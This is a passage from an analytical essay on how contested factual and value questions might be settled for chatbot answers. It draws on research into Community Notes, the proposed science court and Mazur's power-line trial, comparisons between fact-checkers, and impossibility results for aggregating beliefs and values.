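The notes seem to be accurate where researchers have checked them. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about Covid-19 vaccines accurate, and others in which notes cut the resharing of misleading posts by 45–62%. But doctors largely agree about vaccines. Notes about the minimum wage would be harder to grade, because economists disagree about its effects.

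Speed is a bigger problem. According to Laprevotte, about 9% of proposed notes appear, on average 26 hours after the post, when most people who will see the post have already seen it. Professional fact-checkers are slow too. During the 2022 US midterms, the median fact-check took four days, measured from the false story's first appearance rather than from a particular post.

The share of notes that appear also depends heavily on the topic. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed 2.3 million notes and about 213 million ratings:

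| Topic | Share of notes shown |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| All notes | 10.9% |
| Covid-19 and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Climate | 8.7% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

They sorted notes by keyword and could assign only a fifth of them to a topic, so the shares are approximate. Some of the gap may arise because people write worse notes when angry. But a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, cited in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), found that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election never appeared. The Center is a campaign group and a critic of X, and it judged the notes' accuracy itself. Still, its finding is consistent with how the rule works. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) also argues that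 the rule can suppress fact-checks on politically sensitive claims even when the evidence is clear.

Andreou and Sirivianos also found that people disagree along a line that the system doesn't represent, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that divided people least on this other line and 11.7% of those that divided them most. For example, a note citing official job statistics could go unpublished if people who trust the statistics office like it and people who distrust the office don't, whether they are conservative or progressive. Adding a second line to the model wouldn't be enough to publish such notes, because their note terms would still be low, so somebody would have to decide whether they should appear.

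Meta adopted a version of Community Notes when it ended paid fact-checking in the United States, and Laprevotte reports that it has published only about 6% of proposed notes. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion from the panel that reviews Meta's content decisions, is cautiously favourable. The board thought notes could improve free expression if they had enough scale, speed and protection against manipulation, but it saw risks in repressive countries, in some elections, and during crises and conflicts. An official arbiter would also be most dangerous in those settings.

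### When AI writes the notes

X began letting AI systems propose notes in September 2025. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on the site for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes higher on average, though the gap was smallest on the right. Yet only 13% of the AI notes appeared, against 18% of the human ones. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

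Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X's own AI writer wrote 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. AI writers have helped raise the number of notes shown per day by 86%. On 42% of posts with a helpful note, no human had proposed one.

Human raters still decide what appears, but the system is less decentralised than it was. One company runs the site, sets the rules and operates the AI that writes most of the visible notes. If that AI consistently misreads wage data, the same mistake could turn up under thousands of posts, and a rater who sees a fluent note with a link may not check it. The system also deletes notes that look unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings, and Miller and colleagues trained one of its models on what people had previously found helpful.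 Both steps again select for credibility, as judged by a crowd instead of a panel.

### The people behind the procedure

Somebody at X chose the 0.40 threshold, the single scale for viewpoints and the tests for who may take part. These choices involve inductive risk, much as an assertion threshold does. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note, with some safeguards, when its ratings are stronger in every tracked respect than those of at least five notes that X has already published. Adding this rule to X's current system would have published 35,945 more notes over about ten months. In tests of manipulation with the rule added, one established account could suppress 5.6% of targeted notes, down from 24.4%, but five accounts could push through 17.7%, up from 4.0%. Anyone choosing between the two systems has to decide whether it is worse to lose good notes or to show bad ones.

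Enforcement can also affect the ratings. In September 2022 the programme began basing people's right to write notes on how well their ratings matched the final outcomes. The system was meant to avoid an arbiter, but this rule in effect treated the final outcome as one and rewarded raters for predicting it. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that raters in the minority camp then moved towards the majority, and the minority camp's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Controversial topics also attracted relatively fewer notes. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, so the rule may not explain all of this, although long-standing raters shifted more than newcomers did. Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest giving more weight to raters whose judgments are consistent, even when they disagree with everyone else.

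X does publish its code and ratings, which is how outsiders found these problems. Few official bodies are as easy to audit. But better auditing doesn't make what people agree on true. If both camps believe a flattering myth about their country's economy, a note that repeats it could pass easily. If strong evidence showed that a wage rise had eliminated almost no jobs, a note reporting it could fail because one camp refused to rate it helpful.

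Chatbots would make both problems harder to handle. Thousands of people can rate a note on the same public post, but a conversation with a chatbot is usually private, so raters would have to work on standard answers to common questions. When raters can't agree about a post, X can leave it without a note. But if a senator asks a chatbot about job losses, it has to respond somehow, even if only by refusing, and until the raters agree, its developer decides how.

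## Whether disputed questions can be sorted into factual and value parts

A senator who asks a chatbot whether a minimum-wage rise would be good for her state is asking about both facts and values. Before two separate bodies could answer her, somebody would have to split the question, and that person would decide how much each body controls. A single body that kept separate records would also need someone to split the question. American scientists designed a procedure for this in the 1970s, and a sociologist tried the first half of it on a bitter dispute about power lines.

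### The science court

In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz published his idea for a science court, which Pamuk later adapted. He thought governments increasingly faced "mixed decisions", which combined unsettled science with moral and political choices. He distrusted the usual committees of scientific advisers because their members often had preconceived ideas and little public accountability. *Science Court* (Jurs 2010) lists his three remedies: separate the scientific questions from the moral and political ones, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the results. Kantrowitz added cross-examination in 1975.

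The next year, a task force he chaired for the Ford administration set out a full procedure in *Science Court Experiment* (1976). Each side of a dispute would have a *case manager*, an expert who argued its position. The case managers would submit lists of factual statements, with no value judgments, and say which of the other side's statements they accepted. A neutral *referee* would try to settle the remaining differences, many of which were likely to be about wording. The case managers would then argue over whatever was left at a public hearing. The judges would be established scientists from neighbouring fields, who could follow the evidence but would not have already taken a side.

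The court would publish the statements nobody had challenged, the judges' opinions on the others, and a list of questions that nobody yet knew enough to answer. It would not recommend a policy. Martin (1979), in *Can Government Deal with Science?*, gives the example of saccharin. The court could rule on whether saccharin causes cancer in people, and to what degree, but not on whether to ban it.

For a few months the plan looked likely to get a proper test. About 250 people met to discuss it in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, recalls that the anthropologist Margaret Mead arrived as the plan's most famous critic and ended up endorsing a trial run. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had also endorsed one. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president, and the new administration had other priorities. Kantrowitz later said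 that politicians were unwilling to help create an institution they might find hard to control.

The most serious attempt to hold a science court came in Minnesota, where Governor Rudy Perpich proposed one in 1977 for a dispute about a high-voltage power line across the west of the state. A mediator tried to get the utilities and their opponents to agree to the procedure but had failed by the spring of 1978. *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* (Banks, 1980) concludes from this case that a science court might help with narrow regulatory questions on which scientists disagree, but not once the argument has reached the public. If Banks is right, the procedure fails on exactly the questions for which people want a fact body, though one failed negotiation is weak evidence.

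Other critics doubted that anyone could separate the factual parts of a dispute from the value parts. Barry Casper argued that deciding which factual questions are significant generally requires political and value judgments. Mazur, who had served on the task force, thought the way to find out was to try it.

### The power-line trial

Citizens' groups in upstate New York were fighting plans for very high-voltage transmission lines. They objected to the forced purchase of farmland, distrusted the utilities, and feared that the lines' electric and magnetic fields would damage their health. Mazur, who taught at Syracuse University, wanted to know whether a referee could separate the health question from the rest. He wrote to Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, two scientists at a veterans' hospital in Syracuse who had testified against the lines, and to four experts associated with the view that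 the fields were safe. He introduced himself as nonpartisan and asked them all to help him list the disputed facts. Mazur, Marino and Becker later described the result in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, which first appeared as an article in 1979.

Only Marino and Becker produced a list. In slightly simplified form, it said:

1. Fields of this kind can cause biological effects in people.
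2. The fields from high-voltage lines are likely to cause such effects.
3. Nobody can show that any effect likely to occur is harmless.

None of these claims mentions policy, but they are nearly impossible to test. "Biological effects" covers almost anything that happens in a body, so refuting the first claim would require proof that the fields can't have any effect. The second gives no probability at which an effect becomes "likely", and the third requires proof that no hazard exists. Mazur compares this to a claim that five gallons of apple juice a year is harmful. Scientists could check every disease they could think of and still say only that they had found no harm.

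Mazur passed the pro-line experts' criticisms on to Marino and Becker, who rewrote the list. They now claimed that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765-kilovolt line of a specified design would be more likely to differ from similar unexposed people in four ways.

| Claimed difference | Examples of what to measure |
|---|---|
| Growth | Changes in height and weight |
| Biological stress | Blood pressure, stress hormones, digestive and heart disease |
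| Nervous system, heart and circulation | Electrical recordings of the brain and heart |
| Behaviour | Reaction time, short-term memory, coordination |

A study could refute this by finding no more difference between the two groups than chance would explain. Two of the pro-line experts thought the new list was specific enough for them to say it was wrong. A third still found it "almost impossible to judge", but he suggested sensible repairs, such as stating the strength of the field and naming every measurement in advance, so that nobody could ask for new ones after a negative result. The fourth didn't comment.

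The letters also cleared up a misunderstanding. The two sides had been involved in the controversy since 1974 but had almost no direct contact. Marino and Becker believed that one of their opponents thought effects were impossible, so they had opened their list with the claim that effects were possible. That opponent told Mazur that he held no such view.

Mazur then tried to bring the experts together for a debate, but the pro-line side refused. One expert called the adversarial approach "anti-science". Others worried that a hearing would give Marino's arguments credibility they didn't deserve, or that an untested court might contradict the National Academy of Sciences. In his 1993 account, Mazur wrote that he stopped because he had already shown that a referee could isolate the factual issues. Both reasons may be true, but the 1993 account makes the ending sound tidier than it was.

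Mazur saw the same reluctance in the informal hearings that Kantrowitz ran at universities, on the leaked chemicals at Love Canal and on the "Star Wars" missile defence plan. In each, the side that was losing the policy fight wanted to take part, and the side that was winning had to be urged. Politics was more of an obstacle to using the sorted list than to sorting the questions.

### How clean the sorting was

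Mazur came to regard the objection that facts and values can't be separated as a "red herring". He wants to remove only the blatant policy preferences that lead opposing experts to report different facts. Values that all sides share can stay, and so can values too subtle to affect a practical decision. This is much less than the complete separation that many philosophers think impossible, and it is probably all a fact body needs. But it isn't always obvious in advance which values are too subtle to matter. In Douglas's dioxin case, the pathologists' judgments about doubtful growths looked like technical details, but Maine relaxed its rules after one of the recounts.

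The power-line list also became testable partly because Marino and Becker stopped referring to hazards, which were what the residents cared about. Their second list covered only whether exposed people would *differ*, and somebody would still have had to decide whether, say, slightly slower reactions counted as harm. It also matters that two of the three people who wrote up the trial as a success had been on one side of the dispute.

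Even so, six experts, some of them hostile to one another, did better than the critics had predicted. Working entirely by post, they turned three slogans into a list that a researcher could use.

Mazur concluded, to his surprise, that the claims still in dispute at the end of his trials were always ones nobody could settle with the available data, so a panel of judges would only have reported that the answer was unknown. He would therefore drop the judges and keep the referee. Martin describes a similar proposal by the lawyer Don Scroggin, in which a referee oversees a single paper where the two sides state what they both accept and explain, in the same terms, why they disagree about the rest. A chatbot could use such a paper almost as it stands to answer a contested question, and a fact body would have much less left to rule on.

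### Whether fact-checkers agree

Professional fact-checkers routinely sort claims. PolitiFact, for example, checks a statement only if it contains a verifiable fact. If this sorting were impossible, different organisations would presumably reach very different verdicts.

They mostly don't. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, compared 11,639 articles from Snopes with 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between 2016 and August 2022. Software found 749 Snopes claims that PolitiFact also seemed to have checked, and 521 of them (69.6%) had the same rating from both. The researchers then went through the other 228 by hand:

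| Reason for the different rating | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes uses a finer rating scale | 98 |
| The two focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims weren't really the same | 57 |
| Snopes checked before the evidence was in | 13 |
| Real contradiction | 1 |

The single contradiction was about what Ben Carson meant by "anyone" when he wrote that anyone involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship. Snopes took him to mean immigrants, and PolitiFact thought he could mean any American. Evans and colleagues would have settled that question at the interpretation stage, before anybody looked at evidence.

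Lee and colleagues count the 59 differences in focus as minor, which seems a little generous. Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise as false, because their salaries hadn't changed since 2009. PolitiFact rated it mostly false, because their office budgets had gone up. A chatbot would tell users the claim had some truth to it if it followed PolitiFact, but not if it followed Snopes.

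In 2018 the political scientist Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker on statements by the 2016 presidential candidates. The two organisations agreed about obvious truths and falsehoods but less often about ambiguous statements. According to Lee and colleagues, Lim had 1,178 checks from one and 325 from the other, with 77 claims in common.

Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, compared the same two fact-checkers, PolitiFact and the *Post*, on President Trump's first term. Of the 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse, 77.4% were also in the *Post*'s database. Where both had graded how deceptive a statement was, their grades had a correlation of only 0.45. They agreed almost perfectly on the most ridiculous falsehoods, but the *Post*'s grades for PolitiFact's half-truths looked random.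 Markowitz and colleagues stress that the two nearly always agreed on whether a statement was true or false, but the method partly guaranteed that result, because the *Post*'s database contained only statements it considered false or misleading. The *Post* has since abandoned its Fact Checker (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*), so nobody can extend the comparison to the current presidency.

All these figures describe claims that fact-checkers had already picked as checkable, which makes the task look easier than it is. Fact-checkers also rarely picked the same claims, and only about 6% of Snopes's had a match at PolitiFact. Casper's objection was about this choice of which claims to check. Lee and colleagues cite an older comparison that covers disputes more like the one over the minimum wage. In it, three fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the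 national debt, and only one of them had examined the influence of racism.

### Whether the public can tell

The public has more trouble telling factual statements from opinions. In the Pew Research Center study *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*, Mitchell, Gottfried and colleagues (2018) asked 5,035 American adults to sort news statements into the two categories. A statement counted as factual if objective evidence could prove or disprove it, whether or not it was accurate. Only 26% sorted all five factual statements correctly, and 35% sorted all five opinions correctly. Random guessing would give a perfect score on either set about 3% of the time, so people weren't just guessing, but roughly a quarter got most or all of the statements wrong in each set.

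Supporters of both parties were more likely to call a statement factual if it suited their side. Among Democrats, 89% recognised "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as a factual statement, compared with 63% of Republicans. More Democrats than Republicans (37% against 17%) wrongly classified as factual the opinion that a $15 federal minimum wage is "essential for the health of the U.S. economy".

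Those Democrats' mistake was somewhat understandable. The statement predicts that the economy would do badly without the rise, which economists could study if somebody defined "health" and "essential". Outside experts helped Mitchell and colleagues write and classify the statements, but the team still set two aside as borderline, including one that voter fraud has undermined the results of American elections.

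When people mistook a factual statement for an opinion, they usually disagreed with it. Calling a statement an opinion seems to be a convenient way to dismiss it, and a value body under political pressure could dismiss an awkward finding the same way.

Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, found that when Americans sorted statements into facts and opinions, random mistakes and partisan mistakes were both more common than correct answers. People who knew more about politics did better. But the more polarised people's feelings about the parties were, the more they tended to see their own side's claims as facts and the other side's as opinions. *That's just, like, your opinion*, a survey in ten European countries, found that people there also had considerable difficulty sorting six statements about the European Union.

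These surveys suggest that many users would think a correct list was biased. They don't show that a referee would fail, because a referee has weeks to work on a list and hostile experts to point out mistakes.

### Sorting the minimum wage

Suppose a state is considering raising its minimum wage from $15 to $18 an hour, and a referee asks a restaurant association and a union for their factual claims. The association says that minimum wages can destroy jobs and this one will eliminate up to 20% of restaurant jobs. The union says that the increase will do no real damage and will lift families out of poverty.

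The referee would send most of this back. "Can destroy jobs" has the same fault as Marino and Becker's first claim. "Up to 20%" is true if a single job disappears, and Mazur noticed the same trick in a claim that supersonic aircraft would reduce the ozone layer by "up to 20 percent". "No real damage" lets the union dismiss any loss as not real. After a few rounds, with figures made up for the example, the list might look like this:

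| Statement | Type | What resists sorting |
|---|---|---|
| After two years, restaurants will employ at least 3% fewer people than they would have without the rise | Factual | Nobody can observe the state without the rise, so somebody has to choose a comparison |
| Workers now paid under $18 will earn at least 5% more a year on average, counting those who lose their jobs | Factual | Whether an average is the right measure if a few people lose everything |
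| Fewer families will have incomes below $32,000 | Factual | Whether $32,000 is the right poverty line |
| The rise will harm small businesses | Unsorted | "Harm" could mean closures or just lower profits |
| Raises for 20 workers are worth one lost job | Value | The answer may depend on how soon that worker finds another job |
| The state has no business setting wages | Value | Some people believe this only because they expect job losses |

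Most of the argument fits into the table, and a fact body could start work on the first three rows. But those rows contain choices that look like technical details. If employers replace staff with machines slowly, the association will want five years instead of two. If the true loss is 2%, the first statement is false, and the union can announce that the fact body has rejected the claim that the rise reduces employment. The referee could avoid that by asking the fact body to estimate the loss instead of judging it against a cut-off.

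The choice of comparison is harder because it is partly a policy judgment, like those the Red Book's committee found in risk assessments. Martin proposes that researchers identify each such assumption and show how it affects the certainty of the answer. Here, the fact body could publish one estimate for each reasonable set of comparison states.

Rewording the statements doesn't settle which ones belong on the list. This list has none about prices, or about teenagers who leave school for better-paid work. The referee can let both sides add statements, but people whom neither side represents, such as customers, would need another way to add theirs.

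### Who should be the referee

The fact body is a poor choice to sort the questions, though it is the obvious one, because it gets to answer every question it labels factual. This gives it an incentive to label too many questions factual, and the value body has a similar incentive to label too many as questions of value. An AI developer that did the sorting could send a question to whichever body was likely to give the more convenient answer.

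A small third office that could sort and reword questions, but not answer them, seems better. Either body could object to how a question was sorted, and if the two couldn't agree, the office would publish the question as unsorted, with both bodies' reasons. The chatbot could then tell the user that people disagree about whether the question is factual. Both political camps should have a say in choosing who runs the office, since partisans tend to mistake their own side's opinions for facts. Politics would still influence where the boundary is drawn, since Jasanoff found that regulators and their advisers negotiate it anyway. The office would put that negotiation on the record.

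An office could not sort every question that users put to a chatbot. It could sort perhaps a few hundred contested ones, and a model would have to apply the office's decisions to new wordings. The office could test the model by giving it statements of the same type that favour different parties, much as Mitchell and colleagues did with people, and checking whether it calls one party's claims factual more often.

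The referee would also need a way to proceed when one side does not take part. Mazur had no power to make anyone cooperate. If chatbots already gave answers that suited the restaurant association, it would have every reason to ignore his letters. If both sides had to consent, the association could block the process for years. The task force planned to choose advocates roughly as governments choose contractors, so a referee could hire an independent economist to argue the association's case. The association might then complain that the economist had argued it badly, but it would have to take part to improve the argument.

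## Whether two sound verdicts combine into a sound decision

Somebody has to combine the two bodies' answers into a decision about what the chatbot does, even if the sorting goes well, the fact body estimates job losses as accurately as anyone could, and the value body weighs them as fairly as anyone could. An old result in economics shows that the natural way of combining these answers can reject a policy that everyone wants.

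### An impossibility theorem

The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. On the standard account, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, asked whether a group could decide this way if it settled its probabilities and its values separately. They wanted a procedure that meets four conditions, whatever the members happen to believe and value:

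1. The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities.
2. The group's values depend only on the members' values.
3. If all the members give an event the same probability, so does the group.
4. The group never picks an option when every member prefers a different one.

They proved that the group can meet all four conditions only by using one member's probabilities and ignoring everyone else's. The first two conditions describe the separation of facts from values, and the other two seem like the minimum for a fair procedure.

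A small example shows what goes wrong. Employers and a union are considering a rule requiring a chatbot to quote an estimate of job losses whenever someone asks about the minimum wage. Having no rule is worth 0 to both. Let S be the possibility that hearing the estimate turns users against a wage rise. The employers would welcome S and think it is 90% likely. The union thinks it is 10% likely, because it expects the estimated losses to be smaller than users had feared.

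| | Probability of S | Value of the rule if S | Value if not S | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | 0.9 | +1 | −2 | +0.7 |
| Union | 0.1 | −2 | +1 | +0.7 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The employers' expected value for the rule is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. The union swaps the probabilities and values of the two outcomes, so its expected value is also 0.7, and both groups want the rule. But if one body averages their probabilities and another averages their values, the expected value is 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.5, and the rule is rejected.

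Better evidence wouldn't change the outcome, because the averaged value is −0.5 whether or not S happens. Taking one side's values doesn't fully solve the problem either. If the value body adopted the employers' values, the rule would pass only if the fact body put the probability of S above 0.67. If the bad outcome were worth −8 instead of −2, each group would still expect a small gain, of 0.1, but the fact body would have to put the probability above 0.89. As the value of the bad outcome approaches −9, the required probability approaches 0.9, which is the employers' own estimate. The fact body isn't supposed to look at anyone's values, so it can't tell when a case like this is coming, and to be safe it would have to use the employers' probability every time.

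Metschl's *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* summarises later versions of the theorem in which one person's values must also dictate the group's if people's beliefs differ enough. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility result to groups whose preferences are more flexible than expected utility allows.

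The problem comes from combining beliefs separately from values, so it is no reason to prefer one body to two. It also affects a single body that keeps two written records, and futarchy, in which people vote on values and bet on beliefs. A single body could avoid the problem by voting directly on the rule, but it would then give up the distinction between facts and values that it was supposed to keep.

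A fact body might also reject the first condition, since its job is to follow the evidence and not to average what employers and unions believe. The theorem would then no longer apply, but a body that ignores public opinion about the facts can still end up rejecting something the whole public wants.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

The main reply is that the fourth condition is too strong. The employers and the union agree about the rule only because they expect different effects from it, and at least one of them is badly wrong about those effects.

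In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin calls agreement that rests on conflicting reasons *spurious unanimity*. His example is a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing, Westernised neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away their way of life, which they see as backward. The rest love that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to add a little convenience without threatening it. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people agree. Mongin thinks their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build, because preferences matter for the reasons behind them, and here those reasons conflict. He adds that this isn't a reason against building either.

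Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give the example of a duel in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Each man values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so he values fighting at 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 or more and prefers it to no duel. They can't both be right about their chances, and it would be odd for society to approve of the duel because both men want it.

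So Gilboa and colleagues require the group to follow a unanimous preference only when all members agree on the probabilities relevant to the options. This weaker condition removes the impossibility. A group meets it exactly when its probabilities are a weighted combination of the members' probabilities and its values are a weighted combination of their values. One body could combine the probabilities and another could combine the values. On this view, the −0.5 in the example is an acceptable answer.

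Isaac Levi proposed a different restriction, which Metschl describes. Each group keeps its own values but reconsiders the option using the other group's probabilities. If the employers accepted the union's 10%, they would expect 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.7 from the rule and would drop it, so their agreement with the union isn't robust. The separated procedure won't overrule an agreement that passes this test, at least when the fact body's probabilities are a weighted average of the groups' own. If every group gains under every group's probabilities, every group also gains under the average, so any positively weighted sum of their values also rises. Separation by averaging therefore overrules only agreements that depend on incompatible beliefs, which is a much smaller loss than the theorem seems to imply.

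Metschl still thinks there is a drawback. People may insist on what they all want even after they learn that they want it for incompatible reasons, and it isn't clear what entitles a planner to refuse them. This seems right about less violent cases that resemble the duel. If employers and unions both want a chatbot to quote job-loss estimates, a value body that refused because their reasons couldn't both be right would need to justify the refusal.

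The conflict would disappear if both groups believed the fact body. At a shared probability of 0.5, each would expect −0.5 from the rule and neither would want it. But on a contested question, people are likely to keep their own estimates. Publishing a range is often more honest than publishing one number, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that spurious unanimity can arise even among people who accept the same *set* of probabilities. If the fact body reported that S was between 10% and 90% likely, each group could still use the end of the range it preferred.

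People might agree to set up a fact body for incompatible reasons. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes voters who unanimously adopt a two-thirds rule for an amendment because the amendment's supporters and opponents each believe that more than two-thirds of voters agree with them. Both parties might likewise vote for an official fact body because each expects it to vindicate them, and that broad support would last only until the body's first important ruling.

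### Combining experts who disagree

Weighted averages have another defect, which matters for any fact body that revises its estimates. Dietrich (2021) illustrates it in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* with a new version of the duel. There are three possibilities: the first man is stronger and would win, the second is stronger and would win, or the second has a better weapon and would win.

| | First is stronger | Second is stronger | Second has a better weapon |
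|---|---|---|---|
| First man's probabilities | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second man's probabilities | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Geometric average | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

Then everyone learns that the second man doesn't have a better weapon. If the group updates its ordinary average, the probability that the first man wins becomes 0.50/(0.50 + 0.10), or 0.83. If each man updates first and the group averages afterwards, it becomes 0.72. In Dietrich's version the second man doesn't mind dying, and the averaged values are 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. The duel therefore has an expected value of +0.08 if the group averages before updating and −0.19 if it averages afterwards, so the same evidence can lead to different decisions depending on the order.

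A *geometric* average avoids this. With equal weights, the group multiplies the two probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and then scales the results so they add to 1. Both routes now give the first man a 0.80 chance. Dietrich proved that a group must combine values by weighted sums and beliefs by weighted geometric averages if it is to maximise expected utility, update correctly on new evidence, respond smoothly to changes in its members' views, and respect unanimity at least when everyone holds identical beliefs.

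His unanimity condition is weaker than the one Gilboa and colleagues used, because people can agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. Everyone might think that Brexit would harm the British economy, some because they believe government advisers said so and were telling the truth, others because they believe the advisers denied it and were mistaken.

This is encouraging for a two-body design, since separate bodies could apply Dietrich's rule. The rule also prevents a kind of manipulation that ordinary averages allow, in which someone who wants a particular ruling on the minimum wage could gain by hurrying or delaying the release of a study. But with geometric averages, an expert who gives a possibility zero probability rules it out for the whole group, however sure the others are, which gives a single partisan appointee a lot of power. The result can also change if somebody splits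 one possibility into two. And the rule doesn't preserve the unanimous choice in the first example, because the geometric average of the employers' and the union's probabilities is also 0.5.

Unanimous experts can still mislead a fact body that collects only their conclusions. Mongin imagines two people who each privately draw a ball from an urn of many black balls and a few white ones, then put it back. Each must then say whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. A person who drew white will assume that the other drew black, and answer "odd". If both answer "odd", both must have drawn white, so the true answer is "even". Two economists who had seen different confidential payroll records could mislead a fact body in the same way. The two people in Mongin's example could correct their mistake just by hearing each other's answers and thinking again, so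 a fact body should have its experts exchange evidence before it records their probabilities.

### Voting on the reasons

The problem also arises without probabilities, when people vote yes or no on the reasons for a decision. Suppose three people agree that a chatbot should warn users about a minimum-wage rise if job losses will be large and if large losses would justify a warning.

| | Losses will be large | Large losses justify a warning | The chatbot should warn |
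|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgments are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. If the members vote on the reasons and draw the conclusion from the results, the chatbot issues a warning that two of the three oppose. In *Group knowledge and group rationality* (2005), List calls this pattern a *discursive dilemma* and illustrates it with a committee on air pollution. He and Philip Pettit had proved that no procedure can always avoid such contradictions if it gives everyone equal weight, treats every proposition in the same way, and has to reach a verdict on all of them.

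The problem can be worse with two bodies. If the fact body is made up of people like Member 2 and the value body of people like Member 3, the fact body will rule that losses will be large, the value body will rule that large losses justify a warning, and the chatbot will issue a warning that every member of both bodies opposes. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, give a similar example about carbon emissions and prove that when the questions are logically connected, no consistent procedure can both give two separate groups the last word on their own questions and always respect unanimous judgments. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, reached a similar result for decisions in which accepting one more reason never counts against the conclusion. In such decisions, if panels with no members in common decide any two of the reasons,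 some pattern of opinions will produce a verdict that everyone rejects.

Supermajorities help in simple cases. When a decision requires three reasons to hold, a panel can avoid reaching a decision that every member opposes by requiring more than two-thirds support for each reason. But when a decision requires, say, any two of four reasons, Nehring shows that no such threshold prevents this. Neither does any other rule that settles each reason separately, except letting one person decide.

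Whether this matters depends on whose decision it is. Nehring imagines two partners considering an investment that pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen. One partner gives the events probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. Both therefore put the chance of success at 9%, which is too low to invest. If they first average their probabilities for each event, they get 50% and 50%, so the chance of success becomes 25% and they should invest. If the money is their own, it would be strange to make them invest against their shared judgment. But if they are trustees for a child, Nehring thinks their wishes have no weight of their own, and the combined estimate may be a better summary of what they know.

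The members of a fact body and a value body are trustees in this sense, and each of them opposes the warning only because of an opinion about the other body's question. Their unanimous opposition is therefore a weak objection to the warning. A warning that all the users opposed would be harder to defend, because the users have to live with the chatbot.

### Why specialised panels can still be more accurate

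List also gives a reason to accept the occasional odd verdict. If people are right more often than not and make mistakes independently, a majority of a large group is much more reliable than any one member. Splitting the group into panels leaves fewer people voting on each question, which makes each majority somewhat less accurate, but the members may get better at the question their panel decides.

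The improvement in accuracy needn't be large. Suppose 50 people judge two factual premises, and each person is right about each premise 60% of the time. Splitting them into two panels of 25, one for each premise, is worthwhile if specialising raises individual accuracy above about 64%. That threshold is only 52.8% if they start at 52%, but 83% if they start at 75%, so specialising has to raise accuracy more when the generalists are already good.

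But according to *Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decision*, a direct vote on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable than a vote on each reason if only the final answer matters, while voting on each reason is clearly better at getting the right answer *for the right reasons*. A fact body that has to publish its reasoning should care whether its reasons are right, since a chatbot will repeat them to users who ask.

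List's calculation supports dividing a factual question among specialists much better than it supports a separate value body. It assumes that each premise is true or false and that practice makes people better at telling which. Panels of labour economists and price economists could plausibly meet those conditions. But it is far from clear that anyone becomes 64% accurate about whether large job losses justify a warning. Independence is also doubtful on a contested question, since economists who learned from the same textbooks or vote for the same party will tend to make the same mistakes, which a bigger panel wouldn't correct.

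The choice of premises can matter as much as the votes. In the three-person example, the chatbot warns if the members vote on the first two columns. If they vote on the first and third instead, with the same opinions, they conclude that losses will be large and that the chatbot shouldn't warn, which implies that large losses don't justify a warning. An office that sorts and words the questions could therefore determine some outcomes without answering any of them, so it should fix the list before it knows how the members would vote.

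### What a two-body design needs

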